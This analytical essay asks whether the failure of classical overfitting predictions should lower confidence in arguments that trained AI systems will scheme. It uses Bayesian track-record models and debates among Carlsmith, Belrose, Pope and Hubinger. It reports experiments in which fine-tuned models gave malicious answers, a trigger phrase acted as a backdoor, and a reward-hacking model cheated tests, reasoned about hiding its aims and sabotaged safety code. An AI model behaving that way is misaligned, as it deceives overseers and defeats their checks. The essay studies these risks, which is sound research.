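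The failed prediction about overfitting and the claim about scheming are both forecasts, so they should be compared as forecasts. The claim about scheming is harder to refute in practice, because it is so difficult to establish that a system isn't a schemer.

Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability that a system is a schemer and gives it a test that honest systems always pass. If schemers pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 24%. If schemers pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 3%. Testing a network on held-out photographs almost always detects severe overfitting, so one well-designed experiment could refute the strong form of the overfitting prediction. No one has shown that any test for scheming is nearly as reliable, so neither a passed test nor the lack of a refutation says much about whether a system is scheming.

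### Narrow training with broad effects

Since 2025, experiments on language models have provided more direct evidence about how character and goals generalize. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrow task.) In each example, a user asked for help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

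On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were clearly malicious or harmful. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment because none of the training examples were about ruling the world or harming people in conversation.

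In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also had none when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the insecure code was not enough by itself. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write such code.

In a further experiment, the model's training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. After training, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. Bad behaviour can therefore be broad and still almost never appear, even in long testing, if the tester doesn't know the phrase that triggers it. The researchers built in this trigger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show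 that models develop such triggers on their own.

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found it by accident while working on another project. Before publishing, they asked researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without saying which were real. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related effect in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks would work, chosen from those Anthropic had used to develop its real models. The model learned to cheat,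 as they expected.

It also began to do things the training had never rewarded. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. After standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked on its own. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem, even if the model wasn't trying to recognize tests.

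The Anthropic team described this spread of bad behaviour as surprising. It was less surprising than Betley's result, because anyone who knew that result could have guessed the direction. The team also tested a prediction. If the model turned bad because it had learned to see itself as a cheater, telling it during training that the tricks were acceptable should prevent the change. When the team tried this, which they called "inoculation prompting", the model cheated as much as before, but most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. Two other teams had tested similar instructions in fine-tuning a month earlier.

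These results support the view that training can unintentionally produce an unwanted character, and they show that success on the training task is a poor guide to that character. Half of the responses reasoned about hiding other aims, which resembles scheming more closely than anything in CoinRun. But this doesn't establish that the model had behaved well in training for the sake of a later goal, and the researchers could read the reasoning in plain text.

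Betley's results give little support to counting arguments. If training had picked roughly at random from all the goals compatible with high reward, we would expect the models' goals to be strange and arbitrary. Instead, the models behaved somewhat like a familiar kind of fictional villain, presumably because they had learned about such characters from human writing. The change was also fairly easy to reverse. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that fine-tuning similar models on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

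The results fit better with an account based on inductive bias. In July 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which a model could learn either as "give bad medical advice" or as "give harmful advice in general". To get a model to learn the narrow rule, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general rule fitted the training examples better for a given amount of change to the parameters. They had to measure trained models to find that the general rule was easier for the network to learn, since a person might have thought the narrow one was simpler.

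## How far one failed prediction should lower confidence

Someone could accept all four premises of the argument from precedent and still be unsure how far to lower their confidence. One failed forecast is a small sample, and a forecast can turn out false even if it was reasonable when it was made. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith develops the second point with a story about a man choosing where to eat.

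### Bob's dinner

Bob lives in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. He ate at a restaurant on Saturday, and we know nothing about his tastes. Carlsmith's intuition is that we should give a "hefty" probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food, and that it would be strange to be confident that he went to a Mexican or Indian restaurant instead. Carlsmith doesn't assume that Bob chose at random, or commit to the 91% that comes from treating every restaurant as equally likely.

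We then learn what Bob did for fun last week. The town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, so similar reasoning would have favoured a film, but Bob played golf because he likes it better. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our view of Saturday's dinner much. The reasoning was a way of staying agnostic about Bob's tastes, and agnostic people often give substantial probabilities to things that turn out false. Someone who gives 60% to each of ten unrelated conclusions should expect about four of them to be wrong.

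In the analogy, the game of golf stands for the networks that didn't overfit. Carlsmith accepts that, before anyone had evidence, his way of reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and he thinks this would have been reasonable. In his view, a philosopher who knew the objections to the principle of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, shouldn't have been very surprised if SGD had overfitted. He challenges his critics to propose another way of reasoning from so little evidence, and to check that it gives a sensible answer about Bob's dinner. In a follow-up he makes a weaker claim, that the count only has to make a Chinese dinner worth considering.

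However, the analogy makes the counting argument look stronger than it is. Restaurants stay open because people eat at them, so 1,000 Chinese restaurants suggest that people in the town, including Bob, like Chinese food. If one investor had opened 990 of them last week without regard to demand, the count would be much weaker evidence about Bob. Nothing like customer demand connects the number of possible goals to the goals that gradient descent produces. Carlsmith also concedes in a footnote that such cases can get complicated, and that "hefty" is the wrong answer under some ways of dividing up the possibilities. For example, an even split by cuisine gives Chinese food one chance in three.

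In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the agnostic starting point because they see the hazy argument as another use of the principle of indifference. Belrose argued more precisely in a later comment that saying there are lots of ways for a network to do something means saying that such networks have a high measure, which is an empirical claim. On this view, anyone who counts restaurants instead of cuisines to predict where Bob will eat has already guessed how he chooses.

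Carlsmith's defence concerns what was reasonable before anyone had tested the prediction. A forecaster who has since seen this kind of reasoning fail on overfitting, where people could check it, has some reason to trust it less about the goals networks learn, where they can't, even if the original prediction was reasonable. How much less depends on how much the forecaster trusted it before and how similar the two cases are.

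### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how these two things matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let $r$ be the chance that an argument of this kind is a good guide, $q$ the probability of its conclusion if it is, and $p_0$ the probability one would give the conclusion without the argument. The total probability is

$$rq + (1-r)\,p_0.$$

Suppose $q = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.2$. With $r = 0.5$, the total is $0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55$.

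We can estimate how much a failure should lower $r$ by treating $r$ as an estimate of an unknown success rate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), whose average is $a/(a+b)$. Each success adds 1 to $a$, and each failure adds 1 to $b$. Beta(1,1) treats all success rates as equally likely, so Beta(2,2) fits someone who started with no opinion and then saw one success and one failure. Another failure gives Beta(2,3), which lowers $r$ from 0.5 to 0.4 and the total from 0.55 to 0.48. Beta(8,2) fits someone who has seen seven successes and one failure, and another failure would lower their $r$ by less.

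Overfitting and scheming are only partly alike, so one might count the failed overfitting prediction as a fraction $w$ of a case. The new value of $r$ is then $a/(a+b+w)$. The table compares the results for $w = 1$ and $w = 0.3$.

| Starting point | Weight of the failure | $r$ | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) | 1 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.3 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
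| Beta(8,2) | 1 | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.71 |
| Beta(8,2) | 0.3 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.74 |

These changes are small partly because both starting distributions treat a middling or fairly high success rate as more plausible than one near zero. Belrose and Pope think that arguments of this kind all share one fault, the principle of indifference, which would make the method either sound or broken. Suppose someone thinks the method is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. This person also starts with $r = 0.5$. After one failure, the odds are 9 to 1 that the method is broken, so $r$ drops to 0.18 and the total probability to 0.33.

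How far confidence should fall therefore depends on why the forecast failed. The larger drop is appropriate for an argument that treats individual goals as equally likely, because that argument shares a fault that the overfitting record exposed. The record exposed no such fault in an argument that weighs programs or parameter settings, so something like the 0.3 row is more reasonable there.

### Which claims belong in the record

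Beta(2,2) and Beta(8,2) represent imaginary track records. A real track record would depend on which claims it included. A narrow record would include only counting arguments about what training selects, and overfitting is almost the only such case anyone has been able to check. A broad record would include every claim about deep learning that people derived from theory instead of from trained networks. Some well-known entries are below.

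| Claim | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with more parameters than examples will overfit | richness of the hypothesis class | mostly failed |
| High-order polynomials will overfit | the same | held for ordinary fits without a penalty |
| Gradient descent will get stuck in bad local minima | the shape of the error surface, worst-case difficulty | mostly failed for large networks |
| Wide networks will act like linear models with fixed features | mathematics of infinite width | holds in that limit, but describes real networks poorly |
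| The best step size for a narrow network will also suit a wide one, after a known correction | mathematics of a different infinite-width limit | held |

The claim about local minima failed in much the same way as the one about overfitting. Gradient descent makes only small improvements, so it can stop at parameters that are better than their neighbours but far worse than the best. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding suitable weights for a network of only three units is NP-complete, which implies that no efficient method succeeds on every set of examples unless P = NP. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a 2015 review that people had commonly expected gradient descent to get trapped, but that bad minima are rarely a problem in large networks. As with overfitting, people had used a theorem about the worst case to predict what would happen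 in ordinary cases. The prediction was partly right for small networks, which in the 1990s often ended up with training error well above the lowest possible.

#### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

The claims about width come from theorists who studied what happens as the number of units in each layer, $N$, goes to infinity. The answer depends on how the parameters scale with $N$. In the neural tangent kernel limit, each parameter moves by only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ during training, which is too little to change the network's internal features, so training amounts to linear regression on the features it started with. Theorists could prove much about such networks, including bounds on their error. But real networks learn new features, and researchers have found that ordinary finite-width networks outperform their infinite-width counterparts.

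With another scaling, the features continue to change even at infinite width. Greg Yang developed a general framework that covers both cases and used it to derive a rule for adjusting training settings as networks get wider. An example shows part of the reasoning. Suppose a unit adds up inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight, and a training step changes every weight by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by 1 if there are 100 inputs but by 100 if there are 10,000, and a change that large would wreck the training. Dividing the step size by 100 brings the change back to 1.

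With the full rule, a developer can search for good settings on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use them on a wide one. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It did better than the published results for a model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. Belrose and Pope's statement that wider networks never generalize worse applies to networks trained by this rule, so their argument from classical theory's failed prediction relies on other theory that succeeded.

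#### How far the successes go

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Simon and colleagues, treats this rule as a leading example of a new kind of theory it calls learning mechanics. Its goal is to predict average cases accurately, using coarse measurements such as a network's overall loss. This deliberately departs from the older theory, which Vapnik said must analyse the worst case. Simon and colleagues also point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, to regular relationships between a network's size, its data and its loss, and to evidence that different networks learn similar internal representations.

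The alignment researcher LawrenceC, who writes on LessWrong, objected in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that most work in learning mechanics explains results that people already knew. He accepted rules for adjusting settings as the main exception, but noted that people can also find these rules by experiment or from a very simple model, and that engineers had told him the academic theories were not useful in practice for large language models. He added that learning mechanics doesn't even try to discover what algorithm a particular network has learned. If so, its successes are only distantly related to claims about goals and should count as a small fraction of a case, as should the failed overfitting prediction.

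Three days later, LawrenceC (2026) partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He credits the infinite-width work with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. He had thought the rule for widths was one brilliant person's achievement, but learned that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through random networks. He guesses he missed that work because another line of research is also called mean field theory. He still thinks that the random-label experiments and Nagarajan and Kolter's results are damning for older approaches to generalization, and that nobody has established a theory of why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

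#### Who chooses the cases

LawrenceC's change of mind shows how much such a list depends on what the person compiling it knows. If someone starts at Beta(2,2) and adds the failures about overfitting and local minima, $r$ falls to 0.33 and the total probability falls from 0.55 to 0.43. Including the success about step sizes raises the total to 0.50, and including the polynomials as well returns it to 0.55. All these lists are defensible, and people are likely to remember dramatic failures better than successes that have become routine engineering.

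A record drawn only from methods in current use will also make pessimistic forecasts look less accurate than they were. People write about SGD on large networks because it works. Methods that overfitted, such as unpenalized high-order polynomials, fell out of use for difficult problems, and people stopped writing about them.

The basis for each prediction matters more than the count of successes and failures. The two predictions that clearly failed were inferred from what could happen, without an account of what gradient descent does to the parameters. The successful prediction about step sizes came from calculating what gradient descent does to them. The tangent kernel also came from such a calculation, but it was misleading because the calculation used a limit in which networks don't learn features. So an argument based on a close analysis of training can still be wrong if it idealizes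 the process.

Carlsmith's 2023 report contains two arguments for scheming that consider the path training takes, and he complains that Belrose and Pope left them out. In one, training happens to give a system a long-term goal that goes along with high reward, and the system starts scheming once it understands its situation. In the other, training changes the goal of a system that already understands its situation, and the easiest change that produces the highest reward turns it into a schemer. He says both arguments rely partly on the wide variety of goals that can lead to scheming, so the failed overfitting prediction has some bearing on them. But neither assumes that training picks among goals at random. They describe what gradient descent might do without calculating it, and the table contains nothing quite like them.

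### What remains without the argument

In the formula, distrusting the argument moves the total probability toward $p_0$ rather than zero. Even if $r$ were zero, the total in the example would be 0.2. If $p_0$ is instead 0.001, the most that Belrose and Pope give to spontaneous scheming, then with Beta(2,2) and $q = 0.9$ the total is still 0.36 after one failed prediction. It would fall below 1% only after 196 failures in a row. Someone who assigns scheming a very low probability must therefore have rejected the argument almost completely for other reasons, and must also have grounds for a very low $p_0$, which are the main point of disagreement.

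Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, give one reason to start with low confidence. Their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and that one could even claim most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. But nobody takes the poisoning idea seriously without specific evidence, and they think the same applies to the idea that AI systems that act friendly secretly have hostile goals.

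The comparison depends on knowledge that we have about colleagues but not about future AI systems. Millions of people have brought food to work, and almost none of them poisoned it. We have no such record for systems capable enough to scheme successfully. Job applicants and politicians also hide their motives quite often when others are choosing among them based on their behaviour. A system in training is closer to their position than to that of a colleague sharing cookies.

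Belrose offers a more direct case for a low $p_0$. Developers are trying hard to make their systems behave well, and humans wrote nearly all the text those systems learn from, so it is full of human values and concepts. She also thinks that language models already generalize fairly well to subjects outside their training. This evidence is about the systems themselves, so it would count regardless of what happened with the overfitting prediction. The same is true of the experiments in which narrow training produced broad misbehaviour, but they support a higher $p_0$.

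#### Which property does training prefer?

The overfitting record could also lower $p_0$ directly. Carlsmith imagines that Bob, on a visit to another city, went out of his way to find a Mexican restaurant among many more Chinese ones. That would be evidence about his tastes and would make a Chinese dinner on Saturday less likely. Likewise, the success of large networks might reveal a preference in SGD that also works against schemers. Making this argument requires naming a property X and showing that SGD prefers networks with X and that schemers lack it. Carlsmith is interested in arguments of this form but says he hasn't yet heard a good candidate for X.

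He considers a few himself. "Natural" is too vague for us to judge whether schemers have it. "Behaves similarly on training examples and new ones" seems more promising, but in one sense a schemer does this too, since it pursues the same goal in both settings. Simplicity is the usual explanation for the lack of overfitting, but whether it counts against schemers is the point at issue in the simplicity argument.

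Carlsmith also wants X to yield correct predictions about systems that learn a wrong goal without scheming. This is a demanding test. Training produced the CoinRun agent that ran to the right and ignored the coin, so if training tends to produce networks with X, that agent probably has X. An X that amounts to "has the goal its trainers intended" fails the test, because the agent did not learn that goal.

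Belrose and Pope's own best candidate is a preference for smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually. They argue that a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. Belrose traces this preference to the distribution of functions that very wide networks compute when their parameters are random. Carlsmith replied that active evidence of this kind, if it exists, is a much more interesting subject than the merits of counting arguments, and could quickly outweigh those arguments.

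### Reassuring claims made in advance

The argument from smoothness is also partly a priori. Researchers have good mathematical and experimental support for networks' bias toward smooth functions, at least in simpler settings. But Belrose and Pope use that bias to infer what goals and plans a much more capable system will have, and nobody has tested that step. If the failed overfitting prediction is a reason to distrust general reasoning about what training selects, it is also a reason to distrust this argument.

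The argument also has specific weaknesses. Smoothness depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Adding "not" to a request barely changes the text, but a useful language model has to respond quite differently. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model's behavior switch abruptly, as Betley and colleagues showed with a trigger phrase, though they built in the trigger themselves. And the mathematics of very wide random networks is closely related to the tangent kernel, which left out feature learning.

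The formula applies to reassuring arguments as well. Suppose the probability of scheming is 0.1% if the argument from smoothness is a good guide, and 20% without it. At $r = 0.5$, the total is about 10%. If a failed forecast lowers $r$ to 0.4, the total rises to about 12%, so trusting theory less raises the estimated probability of scheming. Even if the argument ruled out scheming completely, lowering the total from 20% to 0.1% would require being at least 99.5% sure of the argument. Few people who trust theory less because of the failed overfitting prediction should be that sure of any such argument.

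Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on theory and parables instead of evidence from real systems, but their own claim that training will produce predictable motives is also partly theoretical. They argue that gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network, whereas evolution could only adjust genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. This is a plausible reason to reject the comparison with evolution. However, gradient descent also adjusted every parameter of Betley's models, and researchers rated the results highly surprising.

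As evidence of their own, Barnett and colleagues say that successive versions of GPT became much easier to control as OpenAI found and fixed problems. They also argue that the bad behaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is recognizably human, which contradicts the prediction that AI motives will be alien. Betley's results fit that observation fairly well. But a system with a human villain's motives could still scheme, so the observation is better evidence against strange goals than against hidden ones.

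### An alarming conclusion from double descent

Four years before Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), used the good performance of large networks to support concerns about AI. *Inductive biases stick around* is about learned optimizers, or mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that search for actions or plans that score well by some internal objective. That objective may not be the one their trainers wanted.

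Hubinger was answering a claim that inductive bias would stop mattering as training grew. In Bayesian statistics, initial assumptions have less effect as data accumulate, and some people expected the biases of training to fade in the same way. He thought double descent proved them wrong. Once networks are large enough to fit the training data exactly, they all have zero training error, so a better fit can't explain why the larger ones do better on new data. The explanation must be SGD's inductive bias. If this bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, then larger networks are in some sense simpler than smaller ones, despite having more parameters. A learned optimizer is a compact way to produce a lot of good behaviour, so Hubinger concluded that simplicity would continue to favour it as networks grew.

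Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found it more believable that larger models are more complex, so he took Hubinger's conclusion as a sign that something odd was going on with double descent. He accepted that the effect was real in some situations, but not that it occurred in most realistic ones. Another reader pointed out that the effect disappears when developers stop training at the best moment. Hubinger answered that the important point was why bigger models do better, and that this didn't depend on the peak in test error. Experiments by Nakkiran's team partly support Shah, since their CIFAR-10 networks showed only a plateau when the labels were clean.

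Shah also objected that double descent might not matter for powerful systems, because he expected them to have far fewer parameters than they would need to fit their data exactly. He thought the same was true of humans, who clearly do search for ways to achieve goals, so the case for learned optimizers shouldn't, in his view, depend on what happens beyond the point of exact fit. Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, matched his expectation.

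John Maxwell, replying to the same post, pointed out an ambiguity in the word "simple" that affects both Hubinger's argument and Belrose and Pope's. People use it for functions that change gradually and for functions with short descriptions, but functions often have only one of these properties. A signal that regularly alternates between two values is not smooth, but one sentence describes it completely. Describing a smooth line exactly can take a long list of numbers if the line changes unpredictably. Hubinger's case for learned optimizers relies on short descriptions, while Belrose and Pope's case against schemers relies on smoothness. A system that behaves well until one clear condition holds, and then switches, could have a short description without being smooth. Good scores on new photographs are compatible with a preference for either kind of simplicity, so we can't infer from them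 which preference, if either, will govern the goals of a capable system.
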